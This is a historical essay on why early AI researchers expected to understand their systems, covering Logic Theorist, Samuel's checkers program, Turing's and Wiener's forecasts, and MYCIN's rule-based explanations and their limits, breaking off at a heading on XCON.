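# How AI researchers stopped expecting to understand the minds they build

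## Why early researchers expected to understand thinking machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that require thought when people do them. An AI system is transparent if a competent person can inspect its workings and understand them well enough to say why it did what it did. It is opaque if nobody understands its workings, even with full access to the code and the data. The most capable systems of 2026 are opaque. Their developers train enormous arrays of numbers on examples instead of writing down what the systems know, and then have to investigate what the training produced.

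Many of the people who founded the field in the 1950s expected a machine that reasoned to be easier to understand than a person who reasoned, because somebody had built it. Some also hoped that the machine would help explain the human mind. The expectation was never universal. Alan Turing published a different forecast in 1950, before the field had a name, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a public warning along similar lines ten years later.

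### A program offered as a theory of thought

In symbolic AI, programs manipulate statements and rules that people have written in readable symbols. The first well-known symbolic AI program was Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, built it in the mid-1950s with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They wanted more from it than proofs, and according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell's steady aim from the autumn of 1955 was to use computer simulation as the main tool for understanding the mind.

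Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, presented the program to psychologists as a theory. They held that explaining a piece of behavior means giving a program of simple, fully definite operations that generates it. In their comparison, a program describes a thinker as a differential equation describes an electrical circuit. They wrote that the vagueness of psychological terms such as "insight" would "disappear" once researchers described the phenomena as programs. Their approach assumed that researchers understood the program and could use it to explain the mind, which they did not yet understand.

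The main experiment ran on a RAND computer with 4,096 words of fast memory. Newell and colleagues loaded Logic Theorist with the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. Trying every possible proof in turn would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems the program proved in minutes, so the interesting question was how it narrowed the search.

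The program narrowed the search by working backward from the target. In substitution, it looked for an axiom or proved theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing variables. In detachment, it looked for a theorem of the form "A implies the target" and made A the new problem. In chaining, if the target was "a implies c" and the program already had "a implies b", it only had to prove "b implies c".

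To prove "p implies p", the program first tries substitution, which fails because its memory holds no similar theorem. It then tries detachment and finds a theorem that can be rewritten as "p implies (p implies p)". This would prove the target if p itself were provable, but it isn't. Later the program tries chaining. It finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves it to prove "(p or p) implies p", an axiom. Newell and colleagues could have the computer print every step, including the failures, in as much detail as they liked.

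Logic Theorist's makers proposed comparing the program's printout with the words of a person thinking aloud over the same problem. They treated thinking aloud as behavior, like circling an answer on a test, rather than as the person's theory of his own mind. What it revealed about hidden processes was a separate question. They thought that question was easy to answer for the machine, because they could determine exactly how the printed record corresponded to the internal process. Researchers now call this property faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what caused an output rather than just sounding plausible. Logic Theorist's makers got it with almost no extra work, but they noticed that an observer's impression of how much blind trial and error the program did would depend on how much of the record it printed.

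All this was weak evidence about how people think. Newell and colleagues had built the program to prove theorems, without fitting it to human data, and had compared it only with general descriptions in the psychological literature. They argued instead that their program could solve the problems, and that no rival theory had been specified well enough to try. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, was a more serious attempt to match human thinking. It compares its current expression with the goal expression, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation can't be applied to the current expression, the program sets a subgoal of changing the expression so that it can. In a 1961 paper, Newell and Simon compared the program's trace phrase by phrase with the transcript of a student solving the same logic problem aloud, noting where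 the two matched and where they didn't.

The method grew into a small discipline called protocol analysis. A subject talks while solving a problem, and the experimenter transcribes the talk and uses it to infer the subject's thought processes. By the early 1970s Waterman and Newell were trying to automate the inference with a program that turned a subject's words into a description of what the subject knew at each moment. They were by then using machines they could understand as the standard for interpreting people.

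In the same 1958 paper, the researchers admitted that they could not predict everything the program would do, even though they knew exactly what was in its memory at the start because they had put it there. Detailed prediction was possible in principle, but the program was so complex that a person would have had to work through the instructions by hand. Small changes in what the memory held had large effects. Logic Theorist proved one theorem in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems to draw on, failed when it had only the axioms, and succeeded in fifteen minutes when the researchers added a single helpful theorem. With another theorem, a full memory led the program into so many dead ends that the proof took 45 minutes, compared with about 15 when it had just one earlier theorem.

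The 1958 program was small enough to trace by hand, but it included a step that everyone could read and whose success Newell and colleagues could not fully explain. To decide which theorems to try, the program reduced each expression to a few counts, such as its number of distinct variables, and considered only theorems whose counts matched the target's. This cut the list to about a tenth. They called the justification "purely pragmatic" and wrote that expressions with matching counts look alike "in some undefined sense".

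### Named features and unnamed units

The other approach to machine intelligence in these years was the neural network, a program (or, early on, sometimes a purpose-built machine) made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are correct, so nobody writes rules for the task. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea from a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943 to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. In one early demonstration, a room-sized IBM 704 took 50 attempts to learn to tell punched cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

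A perceptron of this kind has one layer of adjustable weights between input and output, and it cannot do some simple tasks. Suppose the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must then exceed the threshold, but their sum must not. The threshold also cannot be negative, because the output has to stay off when both inputs are off. No numbers meet all these conditions. Toosi and colleagues recount that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI at MIT, drew attention to this limitation in 1969, and that it contributed to a collapse in funding for neural networks.

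The fix is to add hidden units between input and output. No one assigns these units a role in advance. For the two-input task, one hidden unit might come on when at least one input is on, and another only when both are. The output then comes on when the first unit is on and the second is off. A different pair works just as well, with one unit for "left input only" and one for "right input only". Training finds a solution but doesn't record which one, so a person has to test what switches each unit on, which takes a minute with two hidden units.

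Compare the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in his spare time, also for the IBM 704. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. As Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the score was a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

with a separate term for the advantage in pieces. Each f measured some feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the center, and each w set how much that feature counted. The program learned the weights. After each move it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and shifted weight away from features that had pointed the wrong way. It also dropped features that seemed useless and drew replacements from a reserve list of 22. Within eight or ten hours of machine time it could play better than Samuel.

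Samuel's checkers program set the weights in its scoring formula, but Samuel had chosen the features being weighted. Anyone who printed out the formula could see how much weight the program gave to mobility or control of the center. Hidden units in a neural network also have weights, but the features they represent don't come with names.

Samuel knew about the alternative, which he called the "Neural-Net Approach," but judged it a long way from practical use because the networks engineers could then build were tiny compared with those of animals. He had also tried scoring positions by abstract schemes that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, and none had worked. Legibility seemed natural in 1959 partly because the readable method was also the one that won games, so nobody had to give up performance for it.

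The vocabulary had gaps, however, because Samuel could not define some of the concepts that expert players appeared to use. He had found other features more or less by accident, and these had nothing to do with checkers lore. One was a quantity from mechanics, the second moment of the pieces about a diagonal of the board. He wanted the program to invent its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. When he improved the program in the 1960s, he replaced the simple sum with "signature tables", which score combinations of features together. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes the new technique, and Samuel thought that it and better learning from recorded games made the program much superior. The features kept their names, but the value of each now depended on the others, so a reader could no longer look it up as a single number.

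### Turing's forecast

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is famous for the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed questions alone. Early in the paper, Turing considers which machines may take part. He wants to allow a machine that works even if its "manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they developed it largely by experiment. A few lines later he decides against allowing every kind of engineering, mainly because a human being grown from a single cell might then qualify, and restricts the game to digital computers. A digital computer could still work in a way its builders cannot describe, although the restriction might seem to rule this out.

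Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing estimated the labor needed to program a machine to play the imitation game. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate the job would take about sixty programmers fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although he might still predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment but, he added, achieves it only with a struggle.

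Turing had almost no evidence for his views on thinking machines. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for them, and the one child machine he had tried to teach had learned only a few things, by methods too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success. But he reasoned that people would turn to learning machines to avoid writing everything out, and that they would not know the parts they hadn't written. Samuel gave the same motive for his own work nine years later, saying he hoped learning would remove much of the need for detailed programming.

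Newell and his colleagues knew what was in their program, Logic Theorist, but could not foresee its behavior. Turing's teacher is in nearly the opposite position, able to roughly foresee the machine's behavior without knowing what is in it. Knowing how a machine works is evidently different from knowing what it will do, and early researchers who expected to understand thinking machines tended to conflate the two.

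### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener, a professor at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a lecture of December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine must stay under human control because people made it. He conceded that people may well be able to comprehend, "sooner or later", the behavior of any machine they can build. But he objected that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, and by then criticism of the machine is useless. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by six months of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production.

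Wiener's working example was the checkers programs at IBM, which after 10 to 20 hours of practice could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded from such cases that automatic programming takes away from designer and operator "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which a machine reaches its results. This was only partly true of the checkers program, because Samuel, who wrote it, could print its list of features and weights whenever he wanted. But no person could keep up with the positions the computer examined in the roughly thirty seconds it took over a move, and that was enough to support Wiener's argument.

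Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 with a piece subtitled "A Refutation". "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote in the core passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, except when it malfunctions, it outputs nothing that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer set.

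Samuel's reply is strong on wills and magic, and Wiener had invited it by writing about slaves and masters. But the two men hardly disagreed about understanding. Everything in a machine may come from what people put there without anyone grasping what follows from it. Turing had already made this point in 1950, when he discussed the claim that machines can never surprise us. He blamed the claim on the mistaken assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences, a mistake to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. Samuel's own program is an example. His 1959 abstract described the right weights for its features as "unknown and unspecified", and he had supplied only the procedure by which the machine found them.

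The press took the quarrel between Wiener and Samuel to be about whether machines would take over. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments that survive in a computer file from 1981, Samuel still called Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and the fears largely unjustified. He based this on the good that computers had done, and did not return to the question of whether people could follow what the machines did.

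### What "transparent" can mean

People use "transparent" to mean at least three things, which causes some of the confusion. They may mean that someone can look at every part of a system, that a person can keep enough of the whole in mind to predict roughly how it will behave in a new case, or that a person can explain why it produced a particular output.

People could inspect every part of Logic Theorist, and its makers could use its printed record to explain why it reached a given proof. But they said they could not follow the whole program without simulating it by hand. Anyone can also inspect every part of a trained network, since each weight is a number in a file. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, asks why people call a model a black box when every bit of it is open to examination. He answers that people lack understanding, which depends on the person looking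 as well as on the machine, so an expert and a passerby with the same access to a system can learn very different things from it.

A system can also be opaque because people lack access to it, which is a different problem. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep its system secret, the people it affects may lack the training to read code, or the scale and workings of machine learning may prevent even trained people with full access from understanding it. One of her examples was a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person asked how to recognize an 8 would probably mention loops, but the network did not break the task into parts like that. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy and education helps with lack of training, but neither helps much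 with the digit network, which is the kind of machine Turing had foreseen. From here on, "opacity" means this third kind unless secrecy is the stated cause.

In a familiar account of the field's history, early systems were transparent until machine learning took over. Héder writes that in the days of symbolic AI, creators could keep their systems under "intellectual oversight", or at least knew that they could look under the hood and see what was going on. The account may be true, but being able to look at a system's parts is weaker than being able to follow the whole, and the parts of a modern network can be inspected as readily as those of Logic Theorist.

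Alternatively, the early systems may never have been so well understood, and later writers may have thought them clear only by comparison with what came afterward. Newell's admission about prediction supports this view. So does the warning of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who held by the mid-1970s that large programs had already become too complex for the people responsible for them to understand. The printed proof record is evidence against it, because it gave a true account of why the program did what it did, in terms its readers already knew. But Logic Theorist worked in a domain with a handful of axioms, where the problem and the program shared the same vocabulary. Medicine lacks this advantage, and in the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program meant to explain its medical advice to doctors.

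## MYCIN, a medical program built to explain its advice

In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, first blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. Doctors treating a severe infection often have to choose drugs a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism, so they cover the most likely candidates and the most dangerous ones, as MYCIN did. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, MYCIN ended up with about 450 rules, about a thousand additional facts in tables, and a list of 120 organisms.

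Many medical programs of the time calculated probabilities and did not try to follow a specialist's reasoning. Clancey (1982) points out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that users had trouble understanding these programs. (William Clancey joined the MYCIN project as a graduate student in 1975 and became its most thorough critic.) Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted rules that were easy to change and that could give doctors a reasonable explanation along with the advice.

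### One consultation with the steroids rule

Rule 543 applies if the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the immune response. It then lists *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) as possible causes.

The numbers are certainty factors. The team asked its medical experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the rule's conditions were true. For evidence in favor, the answer was roughly

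(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterward. A factor of 0.4 therefore closes four tenths of the gap between the earlier belief and certainty, for example by raising a probability of 20 percent to 52 percent. If another rule pointed to the same organism with a factor of 0.2, MYCIN closed a fifth of the gap that remained, giving 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

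MYCIN worked by backward chaining, starting from a question and looking for facts that would answer it. To decide which organisms to treat, it collected all the rules with conclusions about that question and tried them in turn. Each condition of a rule became a new question, which MYCIN answered by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

In one consultation, MYCIN had established the first three conditions of Rule 543 and still had to determine whether the patient, J. Smith, had received corticosteroids. Under Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them. Under Rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defenses against infection) is not immunosuppressed. So the program's twenty-third question to the doctor was whether J. Smith was a compromised host.

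A doctor who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type WHY. MYCIN then printed Rule 343 in English and stated that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced Rule 395, and a third produced Rule 543, with its first three conditions listed as established and the fourth still open. The doctor then answered no, so Rules 343 and 395 applied, the fourth condition was false, and Rule 543 failed. At the end of the session, the doctor could ask whether MYCIN had considered steroids. It printed that Rule 543 could have used them, that Rule 395 had excluded them, and that question 23 was the last one needed.

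*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program found these answers. As it ran, MYCIN built a rule trace, a tree recording which rules it applied and in what order. Each node held a goal and recorded how MYCIN had pursued it, including which condition had failed in each unsuccessful rule. Any new goal that a rule raised was placed below that rule. WHY moved up the tree and printed the rule linking the current goal to the one above it, while HOW moved down. In another consultation, a doctor typed HOW to ask how MYCIN had concluded that an organism could grow with or without oxygen, and it printed that Rule 027 had indicated this with a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asked the same about the organism's staining test, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

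MYCIN produced its English explanations from templates. The team wrote its rules in the programming language LISP from about 60 building blocks, each of which had an English phrase with blanks to fill in. The explanation was therefore a translation of the rule MYCIN was using, so it was faithful, as Logic Theorist's printout was and a language model's written reasoning may not be. But the explanation routines could not read the code that decided which rules to try and when, so programmers built their own knowledge of that code into the routines.

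### From debugging command to design goal

MYCIN only partly deserves its reputation as a program designed for transparency. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the same book, says it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original conception, and its authors could not recall when they first put the idea of explanation into words. Shortliffe had added a command called RULE, which printed the current rule in LISP, to help him debug the program. At weekly meetings, the group noticed that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the program could explain itself only by showing the current rule in English.

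That year G. Anthony Gorry of MIT published an essay about his group's program for advising on acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions by weighing probabilities and outcomes, but Gorry thought the method too narrow to be the sole basis of a clinical assistant. He wrote that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions". It had to use terms a physician could understand, and to identify each step so that an expert could correct it.

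The Stanford group was persuaded at once and spent much of the next two years on explanation. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY, built the tree of goals, and added HOW. This work grew into his thesis project, TEIRESIAS, which let medical experts refine MYCIN's rules without a programmer. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, the expert could follow the chain of rules back to the one at fault. The group also tried to explain parts of the program that were not rules. The method for choosing drugs was written in ordinary LISP code, which the explanation routines could not use, so Clancey worked on turning it into rules.

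The group built MYCIN to explain its advice because doctors are legally and morally responsible for what they prescribe. The group assumed that doctors would not take advice from "an unexaminable source of expertise".

### What doctors asked for and what they used

Randy Teach, an educational psychologist who joined the project in 1980, tested that assumption with a questionnaire. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, by Teach and Shortliffe, reports answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were those who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. All 146 rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2.

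A program's ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Being portable and available at any time averaged 1.14. The doctors considered it unimportant that a program never make an error in treatment planning (−0.25) or an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45). Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was very accurate. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, later based a research program on a similar belief about users.

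The survey is good evidence of what these doctors said they wanted. But they rated statements instead of working with a system, so the survey can't show whether explanations would have led them to use a program, or to use it well. Almost all of them also had ties to academic medicine. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians, although they also write that they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ much.

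MYCIN's advice had meanwhile done well in a test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. Eight outside specialists judged prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases without knowing which came from the program. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 percent of their judgments, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for five Stanford faculty members. MYCIN's lead over the best of the five was only two judgments out of 80, so the test is better evidence that MYCIN matched the faculty members than that it beat them. The judges saw only prescriptions, so the test did not evaluate MYCIN's explanations.

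No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. The team planned a trial on the wards but never ran it, and stopped developing the medical rules in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. For each consultation, a doctor had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, some of which another computer in the same building could have answered. Doctors could not enter an important fact until MYCIN prompted them for it. The program needed a kind of computer that hospitals did not have, and it covered too few infections to justify the expense. Money for the medical side also ran out. The team admits that it had believed in a "better mousetrap" theory, that a good enough program would spread by itself.

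These reasons don't include a lack of explanation, even though the surveyed doctors had ranked explanation first. The team did think that MYCIN's access to its own reasoning was too narrow. Explanation may have been necessary for acceptance, but MYCIN offered a good deal of it and still failed because it was inconvenient and expensive.

### Rules that could not teach

The most serious test of MYCIN's transparency came from an attempt to teach with it. If specialists' rules were readable, students should be able to learn from them. Clancey therefore built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used about 200 teaching rules of its own to discuss MYCIN's cases with medical students. It was running by early 1979. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, Clancey writes that he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

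Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls an exchange that changed his thinking. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient with suspected meningitis might be infected with the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis*, citing the patient's age. GUIDON printed that the age was not evidence for this, even though MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had concluded nothing from the rule because other conditions in it were still unresolved, and GUIDON could not identify age as the condition that mattered medically.

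Age served a different purpose in other rules. Rule 535 says that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is over 17 and an alcoholic, the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* or *E. coli*. The medical connection is with alcoholism, and the age condition stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks. Both rules have the same form, a list of conditions joined by "and". A reader who knows medicine can tell the two uses of age apart, but neither MYCIN nor GUIDON could.

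Clancey's best-known example is a rule that forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight (he later gave the age as seven). The rule is easy to read, but it doesn't include the reason for the ban. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth, which people don't want. MYCIN contained none of this information, so a user who typed WHY could see the rule but not the reason for it.

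The missing reason matters for treating patients as well as for teaching students. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection could kill the child, a doctor who knows why the rule exists will break it. Clancey also describes people in the San Francisco Bay Area who developed a fungal meningitis, caused by *Coccidioides*, without having visited the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. Someone who knows how the disease spreads can make sense of these cases, but MYCIN had only the associations in its rules.

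MYCIN also contained knowledge that its rules did not state. It tried the conditions of a rule from left to right, so Rule 543 established that the patient had meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial. The rule's authors had a reason for that order but did not record it. The top-level rule looked like a logical statement but was a procedure for gathering information about cultures, finding organisms that needed treatment, considering others, and then choosing drugs. By contrast, MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because Rule 535 came before Rule 543.

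The certainty factors also reflected considerations that were not recorded. To ask fewer questions, MYCIN ignored any condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less, and the team sometimes set factors with this cutoff in mind. For example, two rules suggesting *Streptococcus* at 0.1 each combine to 0.19, just below the cutoff. The experts had also let the danger of leaving an organism untreated influence the numbers. The team therefore came to see the factors as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion, so a doctor would have been wrong to read 0.4 as a degree of belief.

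### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted what was missing into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for choosing which question to pursue next. Structure is the set of categories that organizes the medical facts so that a plan can refer to them. Support is the justification for a rule, usually a causal explanation of how the body works.

For Rule 543, the support is that steroids weaken the immune response and leave the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body. The structure places steroids among the factors that make a patient a compromised host, and the three organisms in a family of bacteria that are unusual causes of meningitis. The strategy is to look for risk factors that would add to the list of possible causes before settling on one. MYCIN had only the link between steroids and the three organisms, and its rules did not include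 the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

This is why MYCIN's explanations could disappoint even when they were accurate. The program could print which rule it was using, but not why the rule was true or why it had come up at that moment. When people asked why the team had not published the rules for doctors and students, it gave a similar reason. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that publishing them would not have helped, because the rules "are not readable as text".

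Researchers outside the project were harsher. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, wrote that rules capture only the surface behavior of experts. They added that rules look independent but interact in ways the people writing them have to anticipate, and that new rules often interfere with old ones. Someone could therefore read every rule and still not foresee what the whole set would do.

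### Two repairs and their costs

To fix this, Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate from the medicine. He based it partly on interviews with Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher, who would tell students to ask a couple of general questions before "zeroing in". NEOMYCIN expressed such advice in rules that contained no medical terms. One rule was to pursue the unusual causes of a suspected disease, if it had any. To apply this rule to bacterial meningitis, for example, the program looked up that disease's unusual causes. If NEOMYCIN asked about seizures, a user could ask why and see that it was testing the hypothesis of meningitis, and which strategic rule had led it to do so.

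NEOMYCIN needed a good deal of extra machinery, including 75 strategic rules in 29 groups and about 170 defined relations for describing diseases and findings. Clancey's team spent many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what the rules' conditions were for. When the team rewrote NEOMYCIN's control code in a logic language so that other programs could reason about it, the program became ten times slower and the code became too obscure to read or maintain. They went back to the old control code and kept the logic language for the conditions of the strategic rules. Even then, some of the strategy remained implicit in the order of those rules.

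NEOMYCIN also mostly left out support, because Clancey feared a "bottomless pit" of justifications. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go from teeth to the chemistry of bone and then to the theory of chemical bonds, so somebody has to decide where to stop.

William Swartout at MIT worked on support directly. Users of his system XPLAIN, which he published in 1983, gave it facts about causes in a medical field and general principles of treatment. XPLAIN wrote the advice program from these and recorded each step, so justifications did not have to be added to a finished program. Swartout used it to rebuild much of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. When a doctor asked why the program needed the level of calcium in the blood, it could use the same facts that had produced its code to explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous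 rhythm, so a patient with high calcium needs a smaller dose.

XPLAIN could do this only where people had written down the causes and principles in a form a machine could use, which is much more work than collecting rules of thumb. Schwartz and colleagues reported that programs that reasoned with causal models during a consultation were also impractically slow, even on fast computers, if they examined every case in detail.

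### Experts who could not justify their rules

Both repairs assumed that somebody knew the missing reasons, but often nobody on hand did. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they found that the physicians "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Some answers were so slow and tentative that Clancey did not think they reflected steps the doctor had consciously taken. In ordinary cases the steps between symptom and conclusion never change, so a specialist doesn't need to go through them and may never have learned them.

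Some of the justifications that doctors did have were false. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited this explanation by the time Clancey wrote, but the rule still worked and the story still helped students remember it. So a satisfying explanation of a rule can be wrong about the body and unrelated to how the expert reached the conclusion.

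Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, saw a deeper problem. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argued that beginners follow rules because they have nothing else, but that with experience people come to recognize a situation as similar to ones they have met before and respond without working anything out. If a programmer presses an expert for rules, the expert falls back on the ones beginners learn. An expert system built from those rules could show its reasoning, but it would be a kind of reasoning that the expert had given up years ago.

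The Dreyfus brothers supported this with an informal experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read aloud to him about once a second, and he more than held his own. This suggests that his skill did not depend on deliberate calculation, but his brain may still have been applying rules without his being aware of them. MYCIN's test results also count against the stronger claim that rules taken from experts can't reach expert level, at least for a narrow task, but they are not evidence that the specialists themselves thought in rules.

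In 1983 Clancey took a position between the two. He believed that doctors actually made the basic link in a rule like 543, from steroids to certain bacteria, in their thinking, and that they used the causal story behind it to check a diagnosis or deal with an odd case. Beckett stated his strategy clearly and his best student visibly followed it, which is some evidence that experts can describe more than the Dreyfus brothers allowed. But he was one unusually articulate teacher with one student, and the Dreyfus brothers could reply that explicit advice is just what learners need.

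Ten years later, Clancey's views had changed further. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that in April 1975, a few months after joining the project, he wrote an essay asking why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. He knew every word in the rule but could not see why it was correct. He had also labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know", because having a description of knowledge is not the same as having the knowledge.

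People in the field called a system a "glass box" if its workings were open to view. Drawing on the work of Etienne Wenger, Clancey now held that being a glass box depends on the relation between a program's design and "the practices of a community", not on the program alone. A printout that was clear to the infectious disease specialists who had supplied the rules could baffle a computer scientist. Clancey wrote that if he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students before building any tutor, challenge them to find real cases it could not handle, and have them explain why it failed.

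## XCON and the difficulty of understanding very large programs

A small group that met every week wrote MYCIN's 450 or so rules. When a program is ten times that size and has had many authors, nobody may understand the whole, even if every line is readable. Minsky (1967) anticipated this, and was fairly cheerful about it, in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*. He attacked the "superstition" that people can program only what they can formulate precisely. He argued that a programming language is strict about grammar but leaves the content free, just as a fourteen-line limit would not make poets precise.

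One of his examples was a question-answering program that Bertram Raphael wrote for his MIT doctorate in 1964. Users typed in facts, and the program had to determine whether a sentence like "Dick has a chain" meant that Dick owned a chain or that a chain was part of him. To do this, a separate procedure searched the facts already entered. If chains appeared there only as parts of things, the program chose "part", and if they appeared only as possessions, it chose "owns". If they appeared as both, it checked whether Dick belonged with the known owners or with the things that had chains as parts, and if that failed, it asked the user to rephrase. The program's interpretation could therefore depend on the order in which the user typed the facts.

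Minsky compared this procedure to a court that weighs evidence. A large program might contain many such courts, each able to appeal to the others. The programmer who set the rules for these appeals would have only a sketchy idea of when they would happen.

Minsky also described how programs grow by patches. Warren Teitelman, another MIT doctoral student, had a program for the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals cross a river. When the missionaries got eaten, he typed in a line that made the part measuring progress reject certain moves. A person could add such a line without knowing much about how that part worked or which earlier patches already affected it. If missionaries still got eaten, the next person could study the whole program or add another patch. After enough patches, Minsky wrote, a programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected the problem to become acute once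 several people could work on one program from separate terminals. The program would improve, although "no one of the programmers will understand it all". He conceded that it might also get worse, and that nobody might be able to fix it.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that once many people have patched a large program and its first authors have moved on, nobody knows what criteria it uses to make decisions. People can only add to it, because a substantial change might break it beyond repair. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture summary, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions he wanted to keep from computers, partly because large AI programs are incomprehensible. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Ronni Rosenberg's MIT thesis, argues that the less people can understand a system, the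 more they have to take it on trust.

Minsky and Weizenbaum agreed about how large programs grow but disagreed about whether this was a problem. Neither had a long record of one program's growth to argue from, but XCON, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, provides such a record.

### How XCON chose its next step

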